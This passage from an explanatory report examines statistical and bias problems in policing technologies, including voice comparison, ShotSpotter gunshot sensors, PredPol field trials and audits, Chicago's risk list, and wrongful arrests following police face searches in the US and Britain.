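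Suppose the caller and the suspect share a regional accent that 2% of the country's speakers have, and their other vocal similarities give a likelihood ratio of 10 among speakers with that accent. If the relevant population is the whole country, the shared accent multiplies the ratio by 1 / 0.02 = 50, giving 500. If the relevant population is people with that accent, the ratio stays at 10.

Either figure can be right, depending on the question. In the second case the accent still counts, but as a reason to look for the caller among a smaller group of people. A jury that hears the ratio of 500 may wrongly count the shared accent again as separate evidence. It is also a mistake to compare the recordings with a database of speakers who have a different accent, because features that are common where the suspect lives will then look rare, just as common Pech variants look rare in European data.

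Brümmer and de Villiers (2014), in *What is the 'relevant population' in Bayesian forensic inference?*, noted that experts often refer to the relevant population without defining it. They asked whether the prosecution or the defence should choose the population, whether it belongs to the suspect or the perpetrator, and whether the examiner may use the recording itself to choose it. Forensic scientists were still debating related points three years later, and *Reply to Hicks et alii (2017)* (2017) quotes a proposal to state openly that the evaluation assumes speakers from a given region. Stating the assumption gives the defence something specific to challenge, though the assumption may still be wrong.

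Data may be lacking even for a suitable population. In such cases, *The Voiceprint Fallacy* accepts a verbal scale instead of a number, provided the examiner explains the reasoning and the uncertainty.

Software that transcribes police recordings could also make more errors for speakers of a dialect that is rare in its training data. The usual measure, the word error rate, divides the number of wrong, missing and added words by the number spoken. If the rate were 5% for most speakers and 15% for speakers of one dialect, the transcript of a 200-word statement would contain about 10 errors for the first group and 30 for the second. The rate also counts every error equally, although omitting "not" can reverse a statement's meaning. A useful validation would therefore compare transcripts with the audio separately for each dialect and examine which words the software got wrong.

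### Gunshot sensors

Gunshot detection can skew police records even when many of its alerts are correct. In New York, ShotSpotter microphones pick up loud noises, and the company's staff listen to the recordings and alert police to probable gunfire. According to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight* (2024), the first sensors went to parts of Brooklyn and the Bronx with the most confirmed shootings. Coverage later grew from about 15 to 90 square miles across all five boroughs. The company does not tell the police exactly where the sensors are.

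Putting gunshot sensors where people are being shot makes sense, but it makes police records of gunfire more complete there than in the rest of the city. The maker, SoundThinking (2024), cites a police estimate that people in New York fail to report 75% to 80% of gunfire to the emergency number. Suppose two districts each have 100 incidents, and residents report 25 in each. If sensors detect 90 incidents in one district, it will look 3.6 times as violent as the other. SoundThinking also cites a study in St. Louis County, Missouri, in which police learned of four times as many gunshot incidents in areas with sensors as in comparable areas without them. The company presents this as a benefit, and it may be one for victims, but it would be another source of label bias for a forecasting tool trained on the same records.

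False alerts also occur only in places with sensors. Of 940 alerts in June 2023, police confirmed 122 as shootings (13%), classified 47 as unfounded (5%), and could not confirm the other 771 (82%). Officers spent about 427 hours on the alerts they did not confirm. Critics quoted in the audit worry that sending officers to fireworks and other loud noises leads to over-policing in minority neighbourhoods.

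SoundThinking objected that a lack of evidence does not prove there was no shooting. Revolvers do not eject shell casings, people who fire from cars may take the casings with them, and witnesses often refuse to talk. The company also supplied recordings of unconfirmed alerts that it says are plainly gunfire. The objection is reasonable, but the company could choose which recordings to supply. The June figures are consistent with anywhere from 13% to 95% of alerts being real, and the police did not track whether later investigation confirmed more of them.

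The company's preferred evidence has a more serious flaw. Its contract requires a score of at least 90% on this formula:

alerts / (alerts + missed shootings + shootings dismissed as other noise)

False alerts raise the gunshot detector's score. In Manhattan in February 2022, there were 105 alerts, 25 missed shootings and 5 wrongly dismissed ones, which gave a score of 78%. Another 200 false alerts would have raised it to 91%.

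The formula also counts only the misses that police hear about. If they heard about only a quarter of them, the 30 known misses would mean 120 in total, and the score would fall to 47%. That figure is probably too low, since people are more likely to report a shooting if someone is hurt. But SoundThinking cannot argue that most gunfire goes unreported and also treat the reported misses as a full count.

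In 2025 the New York City Comptroller declined to register a renewal of the ShotSpotter contract, citing procurement rules, not accuracy (*Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal*, 2025). The NYPD's current policy, *ShotSpotter* (2026), addresses how sensor locations are selected. To measure accuracy directly, testers could fire blanks and set off fireworks at times and places unknown to the company's reviewers, then count missed shots and false alerts.

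## Field trials and audits of predictive policing

A trial can compare two ways of choosing patrol areas even when nobody knows the true crime rate. If police hear about 60% of burglaries whichever method they use, a 10% fall in recorded burglaries means a 10% fall in actual ones. Comparisons between neighbourhoods are harder, because reporting rates differ.

### The Los Angeles trial

*Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) compared PredPol's algorithm with human crime analysts in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, the algorithm and the division's analyst separately chose boxes of 150 by 150 metres where they predicted burglary, car theft or theft from cars, usually 20 boxes for each 12-hour shift. Officers then received one of the two maps, chosen at random, for the next 24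 hours. The maps looked alike, and neither the officers nor their commanders knew that there were two kinds. Officers were to spend their free time on duty in the boxes and use whatever tactics they thought best.

After the researchers dropped the days when an analyst was absent, 249 algorithm days and 261 analyst days remained. The same officers worked the same streets on both kinds of day, so differences between neighbourhoods could not distort the comparison.

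The algorithm forecast crime better than the analysts did. On days when officers had its map, 4.2% of the target crimes happened inside its boxes, compared with 2.2% for the analysts. Both figures are low partly because the boxes covered only 0.4% to 1.3% of each division. The analysts were a fairly weak benchmark. In the one Los Angeles division where the researchers checked, the analyst did no better than a simple map of the previous week's crimes. The algorithm used a year of data, and a simple map of a year's crimes might have matched its accuracy more closely.

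In the best-known result, patrols based on the algorithm reduced crime by 7.4%. To get this figure, Mohler and colleagues compared days when officers spent more time in the boxes with days when they spent less. On algorithm days, each extra 1,000 minutes of patrol was associated with about one fewer crime. At average patrol levels, that is 4.3 fewer crimes per division per week. On analyst days, the drop was about half as large and not statistically significant.

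The trial does not show that the algorithm prevented more crime than the analysts did. The estimated reductions were 0.98 crimes per 1,000 minutes for the algorithm and 0.47 for the analysts, with standard errors of 0.43 and 0.51. If the two methods were equally effective, chance would produce a gap at least this large more than 40% of the time. Two of the original researchers later acknowledged, in a paper on arrests, that the data were too imprecise to show that the algorithm did better. Yet CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's guide to what works, describes the difference as statistically significant.

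Patrol time was also not randomised. Days with more crime bring more calls, which left officers less time to patrol the boxes, so crime would be lower on days with more patrol time even if the patrols deterred nobody. Randomisation does allow a fair comparison of total crime on the two kinds of day, and there was almost no difference. Foothill division had 346 target crimes on 62 algorithm days and 347 on 62 analyst days. North Hollywood had 8.7 a day with the algorithm and 8.9 with the analyst. The trial was too small to detect a difference of a few per cent, so these totals do not show that the software was useless, but they are much less impressive than the 7.4%.

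Two of the researchers co-founded PredPol and three others sat on its board of advisers. RAND's independent randomised trial of a different forecasting model in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful drop in property crime compared with ordinary hot-spot policing, according to the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6*. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, note that this result could mean that the programme did not work, that the trial was too small, or that some districts did not carry out the plan.

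### Arrests by race

Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, went back to the Los Angeles trial to see whom police had arrested. These are their counts for the three divisions together, adjusted because North Hollywood had fewer algorithm days:

| | All arrests, analyst days | All arrests, algorithm days | Arrests in boxes, analyst days | Arrests in boxes, algorithm days |
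| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black | 2,245 | 2,164 | 82 | 182 |
| Latino | 2,470 | 2,447 | 67 | 112 |
| White | 755 | 714 | 20 | 32 |
| Total | 5,470 | 5,325 | 169 | 326 |

The racial makeup of arrests did not differ significantly between algorithm days and the other days, either across whole divisions or inside the boxes. But only 6% of arrests on algorithm days happened inside the boxes, so the division-wide figures mostly cover policing that the map did not direct.

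Total arrests were nearly twice as high in the algorithm's boxes as in the analysts' boxes, and arrests of Black people were more than twice as high. Brantingham and colleagues attribute the increase to the higher crime rate in the algorithm's boxes. Relative to recorded crime, arrests were about as common as in the analysts' boxes in two divisions and less common in the third. This explanation is reasonable, but it depends on recorded crime being a fair measure of crime. There were also too few arrests to rule out a change in their racial makeup. In Southwest division, Black people made up 70% of arrests in the analyst's boxes and 76% in the algorithm's. The true change could plausibly be anything from a fall of 4 percentage points to a rise of 17.

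Even identical arrest proportions under both methods would not show that either was unbiased. Suppose Black people commit 40% of the offences in a division but make up 55% of the people arrested, whether officers use the algorithm's map or the analysts'. The trial would find no difference between the methods. In Los Angeles, the algorithm and the analysts worked from the same department's crime reports, and the same officers made the arrests. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the arrests themselves were biased. Their conclusion that predictive policing "did not result in biased arrests" is therefore supported only if it means that the software added no detectable bias to any already present.

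The trial also could not test a long feedback loop. The two methods alternated on the same streets and shared one database, so a crime that officers recorded on an algorithm day could influence the analyst's map the next morning. The experiment lasted five and a half to eight months in each division, less than the year of records used to train the algorithm. It also covered only property crimes, which are less likely than drug offences to produce a runaway feedback loop. A proper test would give each method its own districts and records for several years.

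In Southwest division, 97% of the algorithm's boxes were in the same place the next day and 62% were still there a month later, compared with 27% and 3% of the analyst's boxes. This suggests that if police used the software every day, the same few blocks would get most of their attention over the long run, even if the total number of arrests in the division did not change.

### Where PredPol sent patrols

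Police forces rarely publish their forecasts. In 2020 and 2021, the news sites The Markup and Gizmodo downloaded millions of them from a PredPol server that did not require a password. They analysed 5.9 million forecasts for 38 American cities and counties. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) reports that more than one in 33 US residents lived where the software could have influenced patrols.

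For each of the 38 cities and counties, the journalists compared residents of the 5% of census areas that had the most forecasts with the overall population. If forecasts were unrelated to race, each group's share of residents in these areas should be above average in about half of the places, or 19. It was above average in 25 places for Black residents, 21 for Latino residents and 8 for White residents. Low-income households were over-represented in 27 places. Chance could easily explain the Latino figure on its own, but not the White one.

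In ten places, the forecasts did not follow the general trend for race and income. Some of those forecasts fell on shopping-centre car parks and main roads in wealthier White areas, where residents were probably not the target. But census areas are much larger than PredPol's boxes, so data for a whole area can hide disparities within it. The journalists looked more closely at 46 mostly White areas whose population had changed little since the previous census. In 36 of them, the forecasts fell most often on blocks with a higher share of Black or Latino residents than the area as a whole.

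PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, called the data "erroneous" and "incomplete". He said one Texas department had accidentally created duplicate shifts, and some forecasts were tests the company had run after departments stopped using the software. The journalists kept the Texas forecasts because police had received them. They had already removed all forecasts from outside the dates when departments said they used PredPol.

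MacDonald's more important reply was that some areas received more boxes because their residents reported more crime. The journalists could not disprove this because they compared forecasts with population, not crime. Their audit shows who would live with the extra patrols, but not whether there were too many for the amount of crime. However, *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (The Markup, 2023) cites federal survey figures indicating that Black, Latino and lower-income victims are more likely than White and richer ones to report crimes to the police. If so, software that learns from reports will overstate the difference in crime between their neighbourhoods and others.

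The audit also found that PredPol made nearly 9,600 drug-related forecasts for Piscataway, New Jersey, although the company had defended the software by saying that it leaves out drug crime. Police in Piscataway arrested Black people for cannabis possession at twice the rate of White people. MacDonald said that the company advises against forecasting offences that depend on officers' discretion, but that police agencies make their own decisions. An overseer therefore has to check how a force has set up its software, because the setup may differ from the vendor's description.

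Researchers led by one of PredPol's founders had already estimated in 2018 that the software would have given Latino residents of Indianapolis two to four times as much patrol as White residents, and Black residents 1.5 to 2.5 times as much. They also found a way to reduce the gap with some loss of accuracy. The company did not adopt it because, in The Markup's account of MacDonald's reply, it "would reduce the protection" given to the neighbourhoods with the most victims. This disagreement is about values as well as data, because a patrol can protect a resident from burglary and also make officers more likely to stop her son.

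It is unclear whether these forecasts changed what officers did. In the 11 departments that supplied arrest records, arrests in the forecast areas were about as frequent on days with a forecast as on days without one. Nearly every department refused to say when officers had visited those areas.

### The hit rate in Plainfield

Plainfield, New Jersey, supplied usable records of officers' visits to the areas where its software predicted crime. These records matter because, when officers visit an area and no crime follows, either the forecast was wrong or the visit prevented the crime. The software the town had bought made 23,760 forecasts between February and December 2018. Officers visited the predicted area for only 129 of them, and officials insisted that even those visits were coincidences. Because officers visited so rarely, Plainfield was a good place to test the forecasts without interference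 from patrols.

The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) excluded the visited boxes and counted a forecast as correct if someone reported the predicted type of crime during the predicted shift, inside a slightly enlarged box. Fewer than 100 of the remaining 23,631 forecasts (under 0.5%) were correct. The rate was 0.6% for robbery and aggravated assault and 0.1% for burglary.

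These percentages are less bad than they sound, because the software made 80 forecasts a day while the town recorded only 336 crimes of the relevant types in 297 days, or just over one a day. Even if every crime had fallen inside exactly one box, the success rate would have been only 1.4%.

The share of crimes that happened inside a matching box, 34 out of 336 or 10%, is more informative. Plainfield covers about six square miles, so the enlarged boxes for robbery and aggravated assault took up roughly 2% of the city at any one time, and 14% of those crimes happened inside them. The burglary boxes took up about 3% of the city and contained 7% of burglaries. The Markup judged the software only slightly better than "blindly throwing darts at a map", which seems too harsh for robbery and assault. However, a map of the previous year's crimes would probably also do better than chance, and the journalists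 did not test one.

They also did not compare accuracy between neighbourhoods. Such a comparison would be hard to interpret, because a correct forecast of an unreported burglary counts as a miss. In an area where few victims call the police, the software would look inaccurate even if crimes happened where it predicted.

The company, which had renamed itself Geolitica, did not respond to the findings. The Plainfield police department had paid $20,500 for its first year of the software. David Guarino, a captain there, said the department had rarely used it, if at all, and could have spent the money better elsewhere.

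### Chicago's list

In 2013, the pilot version of Chicago's Strategic Subject List named 426 people. The first model counted how many times a person had been arrested with someone who later became a homicide victim, or with an associate of that victim. Police then adjusted the list using their own intelligence. District commanders received the names with almost no guidance on what to do with them, and most told officers to contact the people listed.

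Saunders and colleagues evaluated this pilot for RAND. Because Chicago would not choose people at random, they built a comparison group from 17,754 other people with links to homicide victims, giving more weight to those who most resembled the people on the list in age, criminal record and risk score. This method works only if the two groups do not differ in ways the data omit, such as what officers privately knew about them.

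Over the following year, people on the list were no more or less likely to be shot or killed than the matched comparison group. Three of the city's 405 homicide victims were on the list. The one clear difference was that people on the list were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. That estimate is based on nine arrests of people on the list and five in the comparison group, and the true figure could plausibly be from 1.2 to 6.7.

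Police said they made the extra arrests because they looked through the list for suspects after a shooting. If that is right, using a list this way can make its predictions come true. Suppose two men are equally likely to have fired a gun, but police investigate the one on the list first. He is more likely to be recorded as an offender, which makes the model appear to have been right about him. The developers later reported that 29% of the top 400 people on a newer version were involved in gun violence within 18 months. If that figure includes arrests, some of the apparent accuracy may have come from the way police used the list.

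Later versions covered far more people. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department’s Predictive Risk Models* (2020) found that 399,412 people had a score by July 2018. Everyone police had arrested in the previous four years, even for a minor offence, received one, while a gunshot victim with no arrest record did not. The model counted arrests even when they led to no charge or ended in acquittal. Police did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019.

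Many people who used the scores misunderstood them. One district commander estimated that 95% of the people with a score were gang members or associates, but the department's own data listed 16.3% as confirmed members. All sworn officers could see the scores, which also appeared in arrest records and helped police select people for targeted busts, the Daily Herald reported.

The inspector general called the scores unreliable as a basis for police work but did not test their statistical accuracy. Neither the police nor RAND evaluated versions 2 to 5. Chicago shut the programme down on 1 November 2019, a month after its federal funding ended. The city had received $3.8 million in grants but never obtained the model itself from the university researchers who built it.

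### Records from unlawful policing

Richardson and colleagues examined 13 American jurisdictions that had used or developed forecasting tools while under investigation or court supervision for unlawful policing. The evidence about the data is stronger in some of their three detailed case studies than in others.

Researchers found that contaminated records went directly into Chicago's system. The city's list relied on arrest records from a police department that federal investigators found had a pattern of using unconstitutional force, and that had also been seriously criticized for its street stops. The inspector general's later finding about arrests without convictions supports the researchers' concern. But nobody has established how many of the arrests in the data were unlawful, or how much any person's score would have changed without them.

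The US Justice Department reported widespread unlawful policing in New Orleans in 2011. The following year, the city began using software from the company Palantir, with little public knowledge. Richardson and colleagues judged that there was an extremely high risk that the software used records tainted by that policing. They based this partly on later litigation, but lacked the kind of direct evidence that exists for Chicago.

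In 2013, a federal judge ruled that the sheriff's office in Maricopa County, Arizona, had racially profiled Latino drivers. Records from those stops may have reached forecasting systems in the county, but Richardson and colleagues could not determine whether they had because too little information about the systems was public.

A document review like this one can show how bad records could enter a model, but not how much they changed its forecasts. To measure that, someone with access to the system would have to identify the suspect records, retrain the model without them and compare the forecasts. The data would still lack the crimes that officers failed to record, even after false arrests were deleted.

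### Evidence from Britain

Mohler and colleagues also tested PredPol's algorithm in Kent, England, for 58 days in 2013, without sending the forecasts to officers. In Maidstone, 9.8% of the target crimes happened inside the algorithm's boxes and 6.8% inside the analyst's. In Sevenoaks, the figures were 6.8% and 4.0%. The Kent analyst relied mainly on where known offenders lived and worked, so the algorithm's advantage was not limited to comparisons with American methods of crime mapping. Because no patrols acted on the forecasts, the test could not show whether they could reduce crime. Kent Police stopped using PredPol in 2018 after finding it difficult to show that the forecasts had reduced crime.

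Amnesty International UK's *Automated Racism* (2025) found that 32 British police forces had used systems that forecast where crime will happen, and 11 had used systems that predict which people will offend. Amnesty argued that these tools reproduce racial bias in records such as those of stops and searches, and called for a ban. Its findings are good evidence of how common the tools are, but they do not measure how much bias the tools add to ordinary policing.

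The National Police Chiefs' Council replied that the public would expect police to concentrate where the most crime is reported, and that visible patrols in hot spots deter offenders. This is a fair defence of hot-spot policing, but it does not address the objection that reported crime may be a skewed measure. The British government has continued to invest in forecasting. In August 2025, it announced a crime map of England and Wales, planned for 2030, to help police predict where offences will occur. The European Union, by contrast, has banned some predictions about individuals.

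### What police still use

No complete public list shows which American police forces use forecasting software, so most of what outsiders know comes from contracts, records requests and journalists. Several of the best-known systems are no longer in use. Los Angeles dropped LASER, a programme that targeted both places and people, in 2019, and PredPol in 2020, according to the R Street Institute. The police chief attributed the PredPol decision to pandemic budget cuts, although the department's inspector general had already been unable to determine whether the software reduced crime.

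In 2023, Wired reported that Geolitica would close at the end of that year. SoundThinking, the maker of ShotSpotter, hired Geolitica's engineers and moved its customers to a patrol-management product called ResourceRouter. SoundThinking said that it had not bought Geolitica's code for predicting crime. But it had bought another forecasting company, HunchLab, in 2018, so place-based forecasting did not end with Geolitica.

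Some forces have kept the patrol tools and given up the forecasts. San Ramon, California, chose Geolitica's cheapest package, which could map where officers had been but did not recommend where to patrol. Elgin, Illinois, dropped the software, and its police chief wrote that officers often felt they could make similar predictions from experience. Few of these decisions followed a finding of racial bias. Police more often cited cost, lack of use or doubts about whether the software worked. A force that drops a tool for those reasons may buy another with the same fault in its data.

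Forecasting has spread to other kinds of police work. The Associated Press reported in November 2025 that the US Border Patrol was using licence-plate cameras and an algorithm to flag drivers whose routes looked suspicious, sometimes far from the border. Local police then stopped some of them, often for a minor traffic offence, and questioned or searched them. Customs and Border Protection, the parent agency, replied that it uses the cameras to identify threats and disrupt criminal networks, and that federal law and internal policy limit their use.

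A system like this has the same label problem as Chicago's list. Officers find contraband only in the cars they search, so they learn nothing about smugglers the algorithm doesn't flag. If they record successful searches more carefully than fruitless ones, the algorithm will look more accurate than it is. Outsiders could calculate how often it is wrong only if the agency counted every driver officers stopped because of a flag, including those they let go.

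## Wrongful arrests and inspections of police face searches

Laboratory tests of face search measure whether the software returns a wrong face, but not what police do with it. Evidence of that comes from case reports, which follow one search to an arrest, and from inspections, in which outsiders examine how a force handles many searches. A case report can show which check failed, but not how often it fails, because nobody writes up the searches that went well.

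### The arrest of Robert Williams

Robert Williams, a Black man from a suburb of Detroit, spent about 30 hours in custody in January 2020 for a theft he had nothing to do with. His was the first publicly known case of its kind in the United States. Kashmir Hill reconstructed it for the New York Times in *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm* (2020), and Williams's later lawsuit against the city brought out more of the details. At each step, someone could have stopped the process:

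1. **Probe image.** In October 2018, a man stole five watches worth $3,800 from a Shinola shop in Detroit. The shop's camera recorded a heavily built man in a baseball cap, in poor light. Police could have decided that the picture was too poor to search with.
2. **Search.** Five months later, an examiner at the Michigan State Police compared a still from the video with about 49 million photographs. These included driving licences, so Williams did not need a criminal record to appear among them.
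3. **Analyst.** According to court papers, a photograph from an expired licence put Williams ninth on the candidate list. The examiner could have reported that nobody on the list was a convincing match, but instead sent his name to the Detroit police. A warning in bold capitals at the top of the report said that it was "not a positive identification" and did not give police probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest.
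4. **Investigation.** Detectives could have checked where Williams had been on the day of the theft. He later found a video that he had posted on Instagram at about the time of the theft, while driving home from work.
5. **Photo line-up.** The detectives put his picture in a set of six and showed it to a security contractor for the shop. She had watched the video but had not seen the theft, and she picked Williams. Another witness had been in the shop, but the detectives did not show that person a line-up.
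6. **Warrant.** Williams's lawsuit alleged that the detective's request left out the poor quality of the image and the fact that the contractor was not an eyewitness. A magistrate who knew both facts could have refused to sign.
7. **Arrest.** Officers handcuffed Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters. The next day, he held the still from the video beside his face, and one of the detectives remarked that the computer must have got it wrong.

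Prosecutors dropped the case two weeks later. In 2024, Detroit paid $300,000 to settle the lawsuit and agreed to change its rules on face searches.

The detectives doubted the match soon after they met Williams, so talking to him before requesting the warrant might have prevented the arrest. The software supplied the wrong name, but the arrest also required decisions by several people. The detectives could say that they had not relied on the match alone, because they had held a line-up.

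### How a look-alike contaminates a line-up

A line-up is a useful test when police suspect someone for reasons unrelated to his appearance, such as a tip from an informant. If he is innocent, he should look no more like the offender than the other five people in it, so a witness with a poor memory is unlikely to single him out.

Face search removes that protection. The software searches millions of photographs for the people who look most like the offender, while police usually choose the other five people in the line-up to fit a general description, such as age, sex, race and build. An innocent man from a candidate list may be the only one there who closely resembles the offender, and an honest, careful witness may pick him for that reason.

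Suppose there is a 20% chance that the suspect is guilty before the line-up, and that a witness picks a guilty suspect 60% of the time. With invented but plausible figures for innocent suspects, a pick then means very different things:

| How police found the suspect | Chance of a pick if he is innocent | Likelihood ratio | Chance he is guilty after a pick |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A tip unrelated to his looks | 5% | 12 | 75% |
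| A face search | 30% | 2 | 33% |
| A face search, and the witness saw only the video | 60% | 1 | 20% |

The last row is close to what happened in Detroit. The contractor compared the same video with the same man as the software had, so her choice added little or no new information. She might have noticed something the software missed, such as the man's build, but face photographs gave her little chance to.

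A line-up after a face search still provides useful evidence when the witness does not pick the suspect. In the second row, that would reduce the chance of guilt from 20% to about 12%. But police may wrongly count the match and the witness's identification as two independent pieces of evidence when both depend on the same resemblance. The line-up can also affect the witness's memory. Someone who has studied a photograph may later remember that face instead of the offender's and identify the wrong person in court with complete confidence.

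### Later cases in Tennessee, Florida and New York

CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, reports in *Facial Recognition Systems* (2026) that a Tennessee grandmother spent 108 days in jail after a face match linked her to a case in Fargo, North Dakota. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that the city of Fargo now faces a lawsuit over an arrest linked to a match.

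In Florida, too, the suspect's distance from the scene was a warning sign. Police in Jacksonville Beach accused a man named Dillon of trying to lure a child away from a McDonald's, and he told them he had been more than 300 miles away. According to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*, the face match was the key evidence police used against his alibi. Dillon was later cleared, and in June 2026 he joined a lawsuit that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) brought against the police department and others. The complaint, which presents his side of a disputed case, accuses police of letting the software "stand in for an investigation". McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, similarly attributes wrongful arrests in Jacksonville to police who treated candidate matches as probable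 cause.

An alibi like Dillon's deserves more weight after a face search than after an ordinary investigation. Detectives who start with witnesses and local knowledge mostly find suspects who could have been at the scene, whereas a search of a large database covers everyone in it, however far away they live. Police who dismiss an alibi because of the match are rejecting evidence that should be used to test the match.

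New York police arrested Trevis Williams, who is not related to the man in the Detroit case, in April 2025 over a public lewdness incident in Manhattan. By his account, police were looking for a man who was 5 feet 6 inches tall, and he is 6 feet 2. A detective can notice an eight-inch difference in height that a face matcher cannot detect. Williams spent two days in custody. His lawyer, Diane Akerman, says in The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report* that prosecutors continued the case even after the defence told them it had evidence that he was nowhere near the scene. They eventually dropped it.

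According to Gothamist's *Legal Aid Society calls for investigation into NYPD’s use of facial recognition*, the New York police say that they do not use face recognition to establish probable cause, and that a match is never the sole cause of an arrest. Even if true, this can offer little protection, because once a witness picks the software's candidate from a line-up, the match is no longer the sole cause. The witness may only have confirmed that the candidate looks like the culprit.

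### The Kentucky ruling

In November 2026, S. Chad Meredith, a federal judge in Kentucky, addressed whether a face match is enough for an arrest. Police had arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud in the town of Florence. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next year after he showed that he had not been at the bank. He sued the detective, Ryan Kilmer, for false arrest and malicious prosecution.

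Meredith refused to dismiss the case. He wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that a person has committed a crime. He also denied Kilmer qualified immunity at this stage. Qualified immunity protects American officials from lawsuits for damages unless they violated a clearly established right, and Kilmer had argued that Osorio had not shown such a violation. Kilmer denies wrongdoing.

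A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case generally assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation, so the ruling does not establish that Kilmer relied on the match alone. Osorio still has to prove those facts. Other federal trial courts do not have to follow the decision, though lawyers in similar cases will cite it.

Meredith also saw "good reason" to believe that the court would have refused the warrant if Kilmer had fully explained how he identified Osorio. Such disclosure may matter more in practice than the ban on uncorroborated matches, because a court that is told only that police have identified a suspect cannot know to ask about the software. In New Jersey, a legislative committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants.

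The word "uncorroborated" leaves open, for later cases, whether a line-up built around the software's candidate counts as corroboration. The evidence against Robert Williams would have passed the test if it does, but not if corroboration has to be independent of the suspect's appearance, such as phone records or stolen goods.

According to the complaint, the Florence police already had a policy that treated matches only as leads. Michigan's report to the Detroit police included a similar warning. Guariglia (2025), in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, cites a Washington Post investigation as proof that officers "routinely" ignore such rules and arrest the most likely match without investigating first. Guariglia writes for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which wants to ban police use of the technology. The cases show that a written rule is not enough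 to prevent wrongful arrests, but a collection of failures cannot establish that officers routinely ignore such rules.

### Counting the cases

There is no official register of wrongful arrests that followed a face match. In June 2026, CBS News put the number in the United States at over a dozen in recent years. The only racial breakdown comes from the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people. CaraComp reports that the group had confirmed at least seven misidentifications, six of Black people. The Legal Aid Society, which represents New Yorkers who cannot afford a lawyer, says it has seen seven wrongful arrests involving face recognition in the past five years. These counts may overlap, so they cannot be added together.

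The true number is probably higher. A defendant may never learn that the case began with a face search, especially if the police file mentions only the witness who identified him. Some innocent people plead guilty to get out of jail. Others are released without charge and never speak to a lawyer or a journalist. In most known cases, the person arrested had a strong alibi and a lawyer who asked how police had found him.

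Even a complete count of cases would not give an error rate without the number of searches or matches to divide it by. CaraComp, relaying a report by the news site Patch, says that the New York police ran about 26,000 face recognition analyses in 2025. At that rate over five years, Legal Aid's seven cases would amount to one for every 18,600 searches. But most searches may not produce a match. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* found that only 81 of 4,006 searches in Scotland, or 2%, had produced a positive match. If New York's figure were also 2%, there would be one case for every 370 matches. The apparent risk would then be 50 times higher per match than per search, but neither figure is a reliable estimate, because Legal Aid sees only some defendants and New York's true match rate could be quite different.

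The racial breakdown has the same problem. How strongly six out of seven suggests bias depends on whom police were searching for. If every search carried the same risk of a wrongful arrest, chance would produce six or more Black people among seven cases about once in 260 times if 30% of searches were for Black suspects, and about one time in three if 70% were. No national figures show which percentage is closer to the truth, and the seven cases are not a random sample of all wrongful arrests.

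The cases also cannot show what caused the disparity. The software may produce more false matches for Black people, as several of the laboratory tests found. Police may also search for Black suspects more often, have more photographs of Black people on file, or check their alibis less carefully. Poor images and skipped checks contributed to individual arrests whether or not the software was biased. To find out whether biased software caused a particular error, an investigator would have to rerun the same probe image with other algorithms and databases. Even if another algorithm returned a different person, that would show only that the choice of software mattered in that case, not that unrepresentative training data were to blame.

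Despite these uncertainties, the cases can help overseers. The documented sequence of decisions is more useful to them than the total number of cases because it shows what to ask about the next match.

### The British police inspection

British ministers relied on human checks when they learned that the Police National Database software returned more wrong faces for some groups. The Home Office said policing was "confident" that its training, processes and working practices protected the public from that bias. It also asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine whether they did, with support from the Forensic Science Regulator.

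The HMICFRS inspection, published on 11 November 2026, covered only retrospective search. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's report, quotes the inspectors' finding that some investigators did not know a search result was intelligence, not evidence. These investigators also did not know that they needed to make further enquiries before taking action. Police use intelligence to decide where to look and evidence to help prove what happened. A similarity score of 0.8 does not mean there is an 80% chance that the candidate is the offender.

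Some investigators looked for corroboration, but not hard enough. In a few cases, the inspectors found that officers had relied too heavily on a result and taken "inappropriate investigative action". They also found that users had submitted unsuitable probe images, including blurred pictures and pictures with several faces, which made the system less likely to return reliable matches.

Police had also kept custody photographs that they should have deleted. This matters for bias as well as privacy, because any group that police arrest more often is more exposed to false matches, and keeping the photographs prolongs that exposure.

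The findings undermine the Home Office's reassurance, because human checks can protect people from the software's errors only if investigators carry them out, and some did not know they had to. But the findings refer to "some investigators" and "a small number of cases" without giving rates, so they cannot show what share of false matches the checks catch, or whether investigators are more likely to skip them for some groups than for others.

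Jasleen Chaggar of the campaign group Big Brother Watch said that police were not logging their use of retrospective search, so people could become suspects without knowing why. Ben Russell, who leads on face recognition for the National Police Chiefs' Council, said that the police were committed to using the technology ethically and proportionately, and welcomed the inspectors' recognition of its "exciting possibilities". His quoted reply does not address the investigators who mistook intelligence for evidence.

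### Data protection audits

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) audits whether police handle personal data lawfully in these searches, which includes checking accuracy and taking steps against unfair bias. ICO (2025) describes the audits as covering early adopters of face recognition, beginning with the South Wales and Gwent forces. The ICO then audited Leicestershire and Essex. In Leicestershire, it looked at retrospective search because the force was not using live search at the time.

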